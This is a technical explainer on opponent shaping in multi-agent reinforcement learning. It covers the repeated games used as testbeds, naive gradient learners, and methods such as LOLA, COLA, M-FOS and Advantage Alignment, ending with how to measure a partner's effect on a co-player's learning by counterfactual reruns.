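# Measuring Opponent Shaping Against Naive-Learner Baselines

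## Repeated games and agents that learn from each other

Opponent shaping is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. One agent, usually called the "shaper", chooses its behaviour, or the updates to its own policy, to influence how another agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea together with an algorithm, LOLA. The paper uses "opponent" for convenience to mean any other agent, including one that the shaper benefits from cooperating with, so "co-player" is more accurate.

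Researchers usually infer shaping by comparing what a co-player learns alongside the suspected shaper with what it learns alongside an ordinary learner, which the literature calls "naive", or a partner whose strategy never changes. They need this comparison because no single move reveals shaping. To judge the comparison, readers need to know which games researchers use and how the naive learner works.

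### The games

Most of the evidence comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and then they play again. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

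The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* interprets the payoffs as years in prison. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the co-player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get −2 each, though they would have gotten −1 each by cooperating.

Repetition lets a player respond to what the other did earlier. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If both players know how many rounds there will be, constant defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. If the game has no known end, there are infinitely many equilibria, and in some of them both players always cooperate. Learners in this game can therefore do better than mutual defection, but the better equilibria are hard to reach.

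Matching pennies is a purely competitive game in which each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the two match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. In Chicken, each player swerves or drives straight. A player who drives straight beats one who swerves, but if both drive straight, they crash. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, while hunting hare gives a smaller reward that does not depend on what the partner does.

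Payoffs for these games vary between papers. In Chicken, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) assigns each player −100 for a crash and 0 when both swerve. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns 0 for a crash and 3 when both swerve. Raw scores from different papers are therefore not comparable without checking the payoff tables.

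The Coin Game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a small grid. A red player and a blue player each earn one point for every coin they pick up, but lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. If both players pick up every coin they can, each has an expected score of zero.

### Policies and returns

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the iterated games, most researchers let a policy depend only on the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe a player completely. These are the probability on the opening move and the probabilities after each possible result of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first).

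A player who always defects has the policy (0; 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move, is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0). Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gains only in the first round and gets −2 in every later round.

The return is the total reward that an agent collects over a game. In an endless game this total would be infinite, so researchers discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* rounds away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below one. Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96 for the prisoner's dilemma, which makes a reward 17 rounds away worth about half as much as one now. Multiplying the discounted sum by (1 − γ) puts it on the scale of a single round. On that scale, permanent mutual cooperation is worth −1, permanent mutual defection is worth −2, and an agent that always defects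 against tit-for-tat gets −1.92.

### The naive learner

A naive learner improves its own return while treating the co-player's policy as fixed. The standard method is gradient ascent. The learner works out, for each number in its policy, how much its return would rise or fall if that number went up slightly, and then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction of steepest improvement. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' policy parameters, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's expected return, the update after step *k* is

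θ₁(k+1) = θ₁(k) + δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁(k), θ₂(k))

Here δ is the learning rate and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ alone. The learner is naive because its update uses the co-player's current policy, θ₂(k), and doesn't account for the co-player updating at the same time.

When players remember only the previous round, researchers can calculate V₁ and its gradient exactly. In the Coin Game, the learner has to estimate the gradient from games it has played. "Naive learner" therefore covers a family of algorithms. Some take exact gradient steps, while others use PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the policy moves in one update. The "selfish" learner in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) is simpler still. It tries a slightly altered policy and keeps it if its own payoff goes up.

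Learning and playing usually alternate. An episode is one play of the repeated game, during which the co-player's policy does not change. A trial is a series of episodes between which the co-player updates. Lee and colleagues call an episode a match and a trial a lifetime. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds in Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, and 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds in *Leading the Pack* (2023), which studies games with more than two players. The co-player's partner can therefore influence five updates per trial in the first setting and about a thousand in the second.

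### Why two naive learners usually defect

Foerster and colleagues started pairs of naive learners from random policies and had them follow exact gradients. Over 50 runs, the average return was −1.98 per round with a standard deviation of 0.14, as it would be if 49 pairs ended in mutual defection and one in mutual cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 pairs of their selfish learners on the same game with two points added to every payoff, and about 6% reached mutual cooperation. Pairs of PPO learners scored −2.0 each in Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, each on its own payoff, and got mutual defection in every run.

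Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the clearest account of the mechanism. They simplify the policy to two numbers: *p*, the chance of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and *q*, the chance of cooperating after it defected. The difference *r* = *p* − *q* measures how strongly a player's cooperation depends on the other's. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. If player 1 cooperates a little more often, it pays *c* for each extra act. Player 2 then cooperates more often too, by *r*₂ times as much, and each of those acts is worth *b* to player 1. More cooperation therefore raises player 1's return only if

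b · r₂ > c, that is, r₂ > c/b

In the payoffs above, a player who cooperates gives up one point and gives the other player two, so the threshold is one half. Discounting at 0.96 raises it to about 0.52, because the reply comes a round late. Tit-for-tat has *r* = 1, well above the threshold. Players who always defect and players who always cooperate both have *r* = 0, so against either of them the gradient points towards defection. For a random policy, with *p* and *q* independent and uniform between 0 and 1, *r* exceeds one half only one time in eight.

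A small example shows how both learners can end up worse off when each follows its own gradient. Let both players begin with *p* = *q* = 0.5, so that each cooperates half the time regardless of what the other did and gets −1.5 per round on average. Neither player rewards the other's cooperation, so both gradients point towards cooperating less. With a step size of 0.1, each player's two probabilities fall to 0.45. If only player 1 had updated, its payoff would have risen to −1.45, as its gradient predicted. But player 2 made the same update, and both now get −1.55. The next update has the same effect, and both payoffs slide towards −2, even though each learner's step would have raised its own payoff if the other had not changed.

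Naive learners have a strong tendency to slide into defection, but it isn't inevitable. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 such learners, each updating on its average payoff against all the others. When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied widely, it reached a forgiving version of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs, because the slow learners were still rewarding cooperation when the fast ones had stopped forgiving defection. No agent looked ahead or gave any weight to the others' payoffs. Whether naive learners end up defecting therefore depends on their learning rates, their starting policies and the agents they learn alongside.

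Naive pairs fail differently, or hardly at all, in the other games. In Chicken, Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model pairs settled on one player swerving and the other driving straight, and which player did better varied from run to run. In Stag Hunt, 90% of their pairs ended up hunting hare. In matching pennies, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners never settled. This fits *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013), which proves that when two players each adjust a single probability by gradient ascent, their strategies may keep moving forever, while their average payoffs approach those of an equilibrium.

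### Each learner is part of the other's environment

In the naive update, the first player's return V₁ and its gradient both depend on θ₂. With a different partner, the learner will therefore generally take a different step, and its next step will start from a different policy. The sequence of policies that a learner passes through is its learning trajectory, and every update along it depends on the partner's policy.

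A partner can have this effect without learning or wanting anything. A naive learner paired with a machine that always defects learns to defect, because cooperating loses it a point every round and brings nothing back. It also learns to defect against an unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth −1 and steady defection −1.92, so a learner that improves its return far enough will cooperate. Tit-for-tat therefore improves its co-player's conduct about as much as any partner could, although it is a fixed rule that can be written in one line.

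*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) considers fixed partners more generally. Against almost any randomly chosen memory-one partner, a learner that follows its gradient until it converges ends up with a policy that keeps cooperating once it has cooperated, keeps defecting once it has defected, or is deterministic. The result depends on the partner's four cooperation probabilities and the learner's starting point.

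If the partner is learning too, each player influences the other, and the outcome can look designed. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) gave two players the same payoffs and the same learning rule, under which each takes the other's strategy as fixed. Some pairs reached mutual cooperation and some mutual defection. Others settled into a stable state in which one player regularly earned more than the other, and the exploited player could not improve its position with any small change. Slight differences in the starting policies determined which outcome a pair reached. Neither player took account of the other's learning, though an observer who saw only the unequal payoffs might well have suspected the winner of steering the loser.

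Khan and colleagues note that each agent's actions affect the others' rewards and observations and, through learning, what the others do later. They reserve the term "opponent shaping" for making use of this influence. But the influence exists whether or not an agent uses it, and a co-player's learning trajectory will differ between almost any two partners that behave differently. A changed trajectory is therefore not enough to show that the partner is shaping the co-player.

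## How LOLA, COLA and model-free methods steer a co-player

Opponent-shaping methods make an agent's learning depend on how its co-player's policy will change. Some add a term for the co-player's next learning step to the agent's update rule. Others change the training objective to the agent's total return over many of the co-player's updates. The two approaches also differ in how much the agent has to know about its co-player to influence it.

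### LOLA's extra term

Foerster and colleagues start from the naive learner and change the quantity that it maximises. A naive player 1 tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the co-player's current policy. A LOLA player tries to increase its return after the co-player has taken one more naive step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here η is the step size that the LOLA player assumes for the co-player. Later papers call it the look-ahead rate. The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because the direction in which the co-player can improve depends on how its opponent plays. Player 1 can therefore change the step by changing its own policy.

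If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added term multiplies the change in each of the co-player's parameters by the effect of a unit change in that parameter on player 1's return, and sums the products.

To turn this into an update, player 1 needs the gradient with respect to its own parameters. Both factors in the added term depend on θ₁, so the product rule produces two terms on top of the naive gradient. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gives them convenient names:

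| Term | Formula | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∇₁V₁ | Player 1's return if the co-player stays as it is |
| Anticipate | η (∇₂V₂)ᵀ ∇₂∇₁V₁ | The co-player is about to move, which changes player 1's best direction |
| Shape | η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ | Player 1 can change where the co-player moves |

The original LOLA update keeps the naive and shaping terms:

θ₁(k+1) = θ₁(k) + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

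Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term by treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant when differentiating. They wanted to focus on the direction of the co-player's learning, and left the effect of the missing term to future work.

The correction multiplies two quantities. The first, ∇₂V₁, measures how player 1's return would change if each of the co-player's parameters increased slightly, so it gives the direction of change in those parameters that would benefit player 1. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how the co-player's own gradient changes when player 1 alters its policy. Their product pushes player 1 towards policies that lead the co-player, while pursuing only its own return, to learn behaviour that benefits player 1. The correction is zero if the co-player's behaviour does not affect player 1's return, or if player 1 cannot alter the co-player's gradient.

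A small calculation shows the effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that both players cooperate half the time whatever the other did, so that *p* = *q* = 0.5, and ignore discounting. The naive gradient is −0.5 for both of player 1's probabilities. Player 1 would gain if the co-player cooperated more, by 1 for each unit of increase in either of the co-player's probabilities. The two components of the co-player's gradient add up to 2*r*₁ − 1, where *r*₁ is again *p*₁ − *q*₁. The shaping term is therefore +2η for *p*₁ and −2η for *q*₁, and the full gradient is

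−0.5 + 2η for *p*₁, and −0.5 − 2η for *q*₁

The correction pushes the policy toward tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Its effect depends on η. If η is 1, *p*₁ rises and *q*₁ falls steeply. If η is 0.1, both probabilities still fall, but *q*₁ falls more than twice as fast as *p*₁. The anticipation term that LOLA omits would push in the same direction here, with a quarter of the strength.

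The correction can also make an agent act against its immediate interest. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2, and the responder may refuse the uneven split, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder's gradient always points towards accepting, because $2 is better than nothing. Hutter found that, for some policies, a LOLA responder's gradient with η = 1 points towards refusing. Refusal costs the responder money now but makes fair offers more profitable for the proposer, which changes what the proposer learns.

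LOLA's update rule includes a term for influencing the co-player, scaled by η. Setting η to zero removes this term and leaves a naive learner with the same learning rate, so researchers who have the code can switch shaping off without changing anything else.

LOLA needs extensive access to the co-player. The exact version uses both players' return functions and the co-player's current parameters, and it assumes that the co-player follows its gradient with a known step size. A second version estimates the derivatives from sampled games but still uses the co-player's parameters. In a third, Foerster and colleagues replaced those parameters with a model fitted to the co-player's observed actions. This version worked less well in the Coin Game, where about 60% of the coins that pairs of LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 80% when the agents could read each other's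 parameters. It also still uses the co-player's rewards and a guess at how the co-player learns.

### Two LOLA agents and the problem of consistency

LOLA's derivation assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, one that does not shape its opponent in return. When two LOLA agents learn together, this assumption is false for both, because each one's update is designed to shape the other.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, called the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and showed that it can prevent convergence. Their example is the Tandem game, in which each player chooses a number, *x* or *y*, and the payoffs are

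V₁ = −(x + y)² + 2x and V₂ = −(x + y)² + 2y

Each player gains from raising its own number, but both lose when the sum moves far from zero. Naive learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1, with a combined payoff of zero. Two LOLA agents each raise their own number, expecting the other to lower its number in response. According to a formula Hutter derived for LOLA without the Taylor approximation, they settle at a sum of about 1.31 when η is 0.1, for a combined payoff of −0.82. As η approaches one half, the sum grows without limit.

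The points where *x* + *y* = 1 are stable fixed points: the naive gradients are zero there, and small disturbances do not drive the learners away. LOLA moves agents off them. Letcher and colleagues' alternative, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1. SOS recalculates this factor at every step so that the update never opposes the one from LookAhead, an older method that anticipates the co-player's step without shaping it. The SOS update is also zero wherever the naive gradient is zero. SOS therefore keeps the stable fixed points and has guarantees of local convergence.

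SOS is stable, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner in Hutter's simulations of the Tandem game, even though two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners. Choosing a learning algorithm thus became a prisoner's dilemma for the people deploying the agents.

SOS limits the damage without correcting the false assumption. The direct remedy is to assume that the co-player is a LOLA agent. A second-order LOLA agent does this, but it in turn assumes that the co-player takes it for a naive learner. A third-order agent assumes a second-order co-player, and so on. If h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ are the two players' updates at order *n*, and α serves as both learning rate and look-ahead rate, the next order is

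h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = α · ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

and likewise for player 2. Order zero is naive learning and order one is LOLA. Each order requires higher derivatives than the last, and the extra reasoning need not pay. When Foerster and colleagues set a second-order agent against a LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma, both did slightly worse than two LOLA agents.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that if the updates of higher-order LOLA and their gradients converge as the order rises, the limiting updates are consistent, meaning each player correctly accounts for what the other will do. But the updates don't always converge. In the Tandem game with α = 1, the update at *x* = *y* = 0 is 2 for a naive learner, 6 for LOLA, 14 for second-order LOLA and 30 for third-order LOLA, and it roughly doubles with each further order.

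### COLA's learned update functions

COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the regress by looking directly for its end point. A consistent pair of update functions, f₁ and f₂, must satisfy

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α · ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = α · ∇₂[V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)]

Under these equations, each player's update is the best small step given the other player's actual update, including how that update depends on the first player's policy. Willi and colleagues represent f₁ and f₂ with neural networks. They sample many pairs of policies and train the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. They then use the trained networks to update two players in the game. The procedure needs no derivatives beyond the second order.

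COLA works at look-ahead rates where the recursive approach fails. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, inconsistency was 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA, but practically zero for COLA. COLA did less well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. At a rate of 1.0, its inconsistency was about 1, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but not close to zero. At a rate of 0.03, plain LOLA was more consistent than COLA.

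Willi and colleagues proved that consistency helps with convergence in a simple zero-sum game where one player tries to minimize the product *xy* and the other tries to maximize it. When the look-ahead rate α is greater than 1, LOLA and SOS move away from the equilibrium unless they start there. The linear update functions that satisfy the consistency equations converge at every look-ahead rate, and faster at higher ones. In matching pennies experiments with a high look-ahead rate, COLA also converged, while LOLA and SOS mostly did not.

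Stable fixed points were a different matter. Earlier work had suggested that LOLA abandons them because of its false assumption about the co-player. If so, consistent agents should stay put. Willi and colleagues disproved this with a consistent solution to the Tandem game at α = 1:

f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1)

At every stable fixed point the sum *x* + *y* is 1, so both updates equal −4 and the players move away from the point. Two agents can therefore shape each other away from a stable outcome even when they predict each other correctly. The arrogance seems to come from mutual shaping itself, and not just from mistaken beliefs about the other player. The consistency equations can also have more than one solution, although COLA's training runs usually reached similar ones.

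The strategies the agents learned depended heavily on the look-ahead rate. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, all the compared methods defected in the prisoner's dilemma. At 1.0, COLA found a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat, with close to the best possible total payoff. In the ultimatum game with a high look-ahead rate, only COLA reliably reached the fair split.

Comparing LOLA with competitive gradient descent isolates the shaping term more directly. Willi and colleagues proved that competitive gradient descent corresponds to higher-order LookAhead, which anticipates the co-player's next step but does not shape it. Its creators had described it as equivalent to higher-order LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs using competitive gradient descent defected even at the high look-ahead rate, where pairs using LOLA learned tit-for-tat, so anticipation alone was apparently not enough for cooperation.

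Small differences between versions of LOLA can also change the outcome, so a result for one version may not hold for another. In Chicken, pairs using a Taylor-expanded version that kept all three terms crashed, while pairs using the exact gradient of the look-ahead return learned to swerve.

COLA aims to find update functions that satisfy a set of consistency equations. Like exact LOLA, it needs the co-player's payoff function, parameters and gradients, but it also assumes that the co-player is a consistent shaper. Willi and colleagues therefore judged it mainly by how well it satisfied the equations and by what happened when both players used it. Their results show that mutual shaping can be made more stable, but they do not measure how much a COLA agent changes an ordinary learner, because the study did not compare what a co-player learns beside COLA with what it learns beside a naive partner.

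When two shapers play each other, their scores alone can hide the shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) varied how many naive steps LOLA agents looked ahead in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked many steps ahead got low returns, much as if they had learned to defect. The researchers then froze one of the policies trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy shaped the learner into cooperating on unfair terms. Both original agents had learned to extort, which means playing so that a learner does best by cooperating while the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains. Their returns against each other were low because neither would give in.

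Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary LOLA produces cooperation. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner, but the simulation starts from the parameters of the real co-player, which is another shaper. After one or two simulated steps, the simulated co-player still behaves much like that shaper, so the agent also learns to cooperate with a partner that punishes extortion. After 20 steps, the simulated co-player has become an ordinary naive learner, and extortion is the best strategy against it.

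### M-FOS: choosing a new policy for every episode

LOLA looks only a step or so ahead, and it must differentiate through the co-player's learning. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids both limits by treating the co-player's learning as part of a larger game, the meta-game. Its parts correspond to those of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem:

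| In an ordinary game | In the meta-game |
|---|---|
| State | Both players' current policies |
| Step | One complete episode |
| Action | The shaper's policy for the next episode |
| Reward | The shaper's return from that episode |

At the start of a trial, both players receive random policies. They play an episode. The co-player then updates by its own learning rule, while a neural network called the meta-policy selects the shaper's next policy. In the matrix games this happens 100 times. Only when the trial is over does the training algorithm adjust the meta-policy, in the direction that raises the shaper's total return over all the episodes. Writing ω for the parameters of the meta-policy π and *f* for the co-player's learning rule, the problem is

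maximise over ω the expected value of Σₜ V₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t))

where θ₁(t+1) comes from π_ω(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)), and θ₂(t+1) = f(θ₁(t), θ₂(t))

This objective rewards shaping without a separate term for influence, because the shaper's policy in one episode affects what the co-player learns, which affects the shaper's return in later episodes. If *f* left the co-player unchanged, the same objective would reward only good play against a fixed partner. The incentive to influence the co-player therefore comes from the training objective and the decision to train against partners that learn. The finished meta-policy is a network that turns observations into policies, and it can't be identified as a shaper from its form.

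With a longer horizon, M-FOS can prepare a co-player and exploit it later. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues' agent began with tit-for-tat. Once the learner had become cooperative enough, the agent alternated between extortion and outright defection. This worked because a gradient learner needs several updates to find its best reply, and the agent changed its policy before the learner found it. In matching pennies, LOLA drifted towards the equilibrium, while M-FOS kept drawing the learner into predictable play and exploiting it.

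A model-free method needs no model of how the co-player learns and no derivatives of the co-player's updates, but it may still have access to the co-player's policy. In the matrix games, the meta-policy received the exact probabilities in that policy. In the Coin Game, it received only records of past play, which a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) condensed into a signal for the agent playing the next episode. The meta-policy improves by trial and error over whole learning trajectories, so training also requires a supply of co-players that can restart and learn from scratch. This is easy to arrange in a simulation but hard elsewhere. Lu and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel when they trained the meta-policy on the matrix games with PPO.

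Lu and colleagues also built a comparison method, M-MAML, that shapes its co-player only through its initial policy. It learns the initial policy that gives the best total return, assuming that both players then follow naive gradients. The initial policies it learned were generally close to tit-for-tat. During play, an M-MAML agent updates exactly as a naive learner does, so inspecting its update rule would not reveal the shaping.

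Two M-FOS agents avoid LOLA's regress because neither calculates the other's update. But they are still independent learners in the meta-game, with the same dependence on starting points that leads naive learners to defect. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each M-FOS agent with naive learners at first and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues later proposed that this schedule works because agents learn to extort naive learners, and extortion rewards cooperation in others. They argued that when two extortioners go on learning against each other, their policies therefore become cooperative.

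### Good Shepherd's fixed policy and SHAPER's memory

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, published a simpler design at about the same time. Their shaper, which they call a mechanism, has one policy and keeps it for the whole trial. In the matrix games a participant with a random initial policy takes 50 gradient steps against this fixed policy. An outer loop adds up the mechanism's returns over the 50 steps, adjusts the policy to increase the total, and starts again with a new participant. With θ_m for the mechanism and θ_p for the participant, the objective is

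maximise over θ_m the expected value of Σₜ V_m(θ_m, θ_p(t)), where θ_p(t+1) = θ_p(t) + γ_p · ∇_p V_p(θ_m, θ_p(t))

Here γ_p is the participant's learning rate. The sum covers the whole learning trajectory, so a mechanism gains by making participants learn quickly as well as by leading them to a good end point.

Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism in two ways, which require different access to the participant. The first calculates gradients through all the participant's updates, so it requires the participant's learning rule and everything that rule uses. The second, evolution strategies, runs the inner loop with 256 slightly altered copies of the mechanism and moves the policy towards the copies with higher returns. It needs only the mechanism's own returns and participants that can start learning afresh for each copy.

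This training produces a fixed policy, which in the matrix games consists of five probabilities, like tit-for-tat. The aim of influencing participants appears only in the outer loop. The finished agent follows the same policy whether or not its co-player is learning.

The method can train a shaper to benefit its co-players. Balaguer and colleagues also trained a mechanism to distribute the proceeds of a common investment fund among four participants so as to maximize their average welfare. After training it only on simulated learners, they tested it on 236 groups of people, who played ten rounds with it. It achieved higher welfare than the standard redistribution rules they compared it with. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over to people, even though it had no access to their learning rules. But this mechanism decides how much money each participant gets, so it controls incentives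 more directly than a player in the prisoner's dilemma does.

A fixed policy also has a weakness, which Khan and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. If the shaper favours any move, the co-player will eventually learn to beat it, so a shaper that cannot change during the trial can do no better than choose at random. To stay ahead of the co-player, the shaper needs to detect how the co-player's policy has changed.

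Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory that could help an agent shape its co-player. History covers the current episode, and strategies such as tit-for-tat need it. Context covers earlier episodes in the trial, so it contains some evidence of how the co-player's policy has changed, from which an agent may be able to infer the co-player's learning rate or goal. Good Shepherd has at most one round of history and no context. M-FOS has both but splits them between two networks, one that plays the game and another that directs the first between episodes.

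Their own method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network for both. The network's hidden state, or internal memory, carries over from one episode to the next and resets only at the end of the trial. Its parameters stay fixed during the trial, so any change in its behavior between the first episode and the last comes from its hidden state. At the end of the trial, evolution strategies adjust the parameters to raise the total reward over all the episodes, the same kind of objective as in M-FOS and Good Shepherd.

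Co-players usually learn from a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of the shaper's hidden state records only one of those games. If the games differ, a single copy is not enough to predict what the co-player is about to learn. Khan and colleagues therefore mix each hidden state with the average over the whole batch. They found that this helped M-FOS in some environments but was not essential for SHAPER in typical ones.

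SHAPER needs no access to the co-player's parameters, gradients or learning rule, in training or in play. Like M-FOS, it does need many training trials with co-players that learn. Unlike Good Shepherd's finished agent, SHAPER's can respond to changes in the co-player from one episode to the next, and an observer could detect this difference. Unlike LOLA, the finished agent no longer changes its own parameters, so it has no update rule to inspect while it steers the co-player.

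### What followed

COALA-PG is one of three further methods that researchers had by 2024. Meulemans and colleagues kept SHAPER's single network with a long memory but trained it with a policy gradient instead of evolution strategies. An action directly affects the rest of its own game. It also slightly changes the co-player's next update, which affects every later game in the batch. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with later rewards from the whole batch. Compared with this, the M-FOS update gives too much weight to the current episode. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with both rules, COALA-PG agents first encouraged naive learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the trial, while M-FOS agents defected from the start. M-FOS therefore failed to produce shapers in this experiment, even though it has a shaping objective. COALA-PG again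 puts the aim of shaping in the training objective, and it needs neither the co-player's policy nor its learning rule.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) drops simulated learning steps. It assumes that the co-player is more likely to choose actions with higher action values, the returns it can expect from each action. The shaper's behaviour helps to determine those values. If the shaper defects more often after the co-player defects, defection becomes less valuable to the co-player, which should then defect less. LOQA's update rule therefore includes an extra term for the effect of the shaper's policy on the co-player's choices. The method needs the co-player's action values or an estimate of them, which requires knowledge of the co-player's rewards.

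Advantage Alignment, from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduces the same idea to a change in how an ordinary policy gradient scores each action. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average for that situation. If A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, the agent replaces its own advantage at time *t* with

A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier times k] · A₂(t)

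where β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the co-player. If it has gone badly, the sign flips and the agent reinforces actions that hurt the co-player. The agent needs estimates of the co-player's advantages, and so needs its rewards, but not its parameters.

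Duque and colleagues proved that, under a condition on how the co-player's policy is parameterised, the LOLA correction can also be written as a sum of products of the two players' advantages. The derivation of Advantage Alignment starts from the aim of influencing the co-player, but that aim is not explicit in the final formula, which does not refer to learning. A reader who saw only the formula could reasonably describe it as a rule for returning help for help and harm for harm.

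*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still uses a white-box method, which assumes access to the co-player's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients. But much of the later work has built on methods that need less of this information. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train language models towards strategies that cooperate and resist exploitation, partly because it takes little enough compute to run at that scale. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the several-player form of Advantage Alignment, in which an agent adds up the shaping terms for all the others, to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Lee and colleagues' DUOS, also from 2026, uses training to discover the form of the update rule.

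In the climate simulation, groups trained with Advantage Alignment ended up with more total wealth than groups of PPO learners. The researchers had first made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original settings, so that the game posed a real social dilemma. As with COLA, the comparison is between whole groups using different algorithms, so it does not show what any one company would have learned if its partners had been different and nothing else had changed.

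## What the co-player would otherwise have learned

To measure how much a partner has changed a co-player's learning, researchers need to know what the co-player would have learned with a different partner. They cannot see both outcomes in one run, but in a simulation they can restart the co-player from the same point with another partner. The result depends on what they hold fixed, how they measure the difference between the runs, and which alternative partner they choose.

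### The counterfactual trajectory

Suppose the co-player starts with the policy θ₂(0) and learns by the update rule *f*. Let ξ(k) stand for every chance event in episode *k*, such as which actions the players happen to draw from their policies and where coins appear on the grid. Beside a partner A, the co-player's next policy is

θ₂ᴬ(k+1) = f(θ₁ᴬ(k), θ₂ᴬ(k), ξ(k))

where θ₁ᴬ(k) is the policy that A plays in episode *k*. Repeating this step gives the co-player's learning trajectory beside A. To get the counterfactual trajectory, researchers keep θ₂(0), *f* and every ξ(k), replace A with another partner B, and run the learning again. The displacement over *N* updates is

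D(A, B) = (1/N) · Σₖ d(θ₂ᴬ(k), θ₂ᴮ(k))

where *d* is a distance between two policies. Someone who cares only about the outcome can use the distance after the last update instead of the average.

Partners A and B may both react to the co-player. After the first update, they therefore play differently both because they are different agents and because they now face different co-players. The effect of replacing the partner includes both of these differences, but not differences in the co-player's learning rate or starting policy. If either of those varies, the comparison can't separate its effect from the partner's.

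The definition follows the usual treatment of interventions in causal inference. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) that an intervention on a simulated system replaces one of its equations and leaves the other equations and all the random inputs unchanged. Two runs with the same random inputs show what would have happened to the same individual with and without the intervention, which no experiment on people can do.

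The usual way to hold the random inputs fixed is to give both runs the same seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. This doesn't guarantee that each event gets the same random number in both runs, because the generator produces a fixed list and each event takes whichever number comes next. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated placebo vaccine. The placebo protects nobody, but the program still draws a number to check whether it worked, so every later event in the epidemic gets a different number from the one it had in the run without the vaccine.

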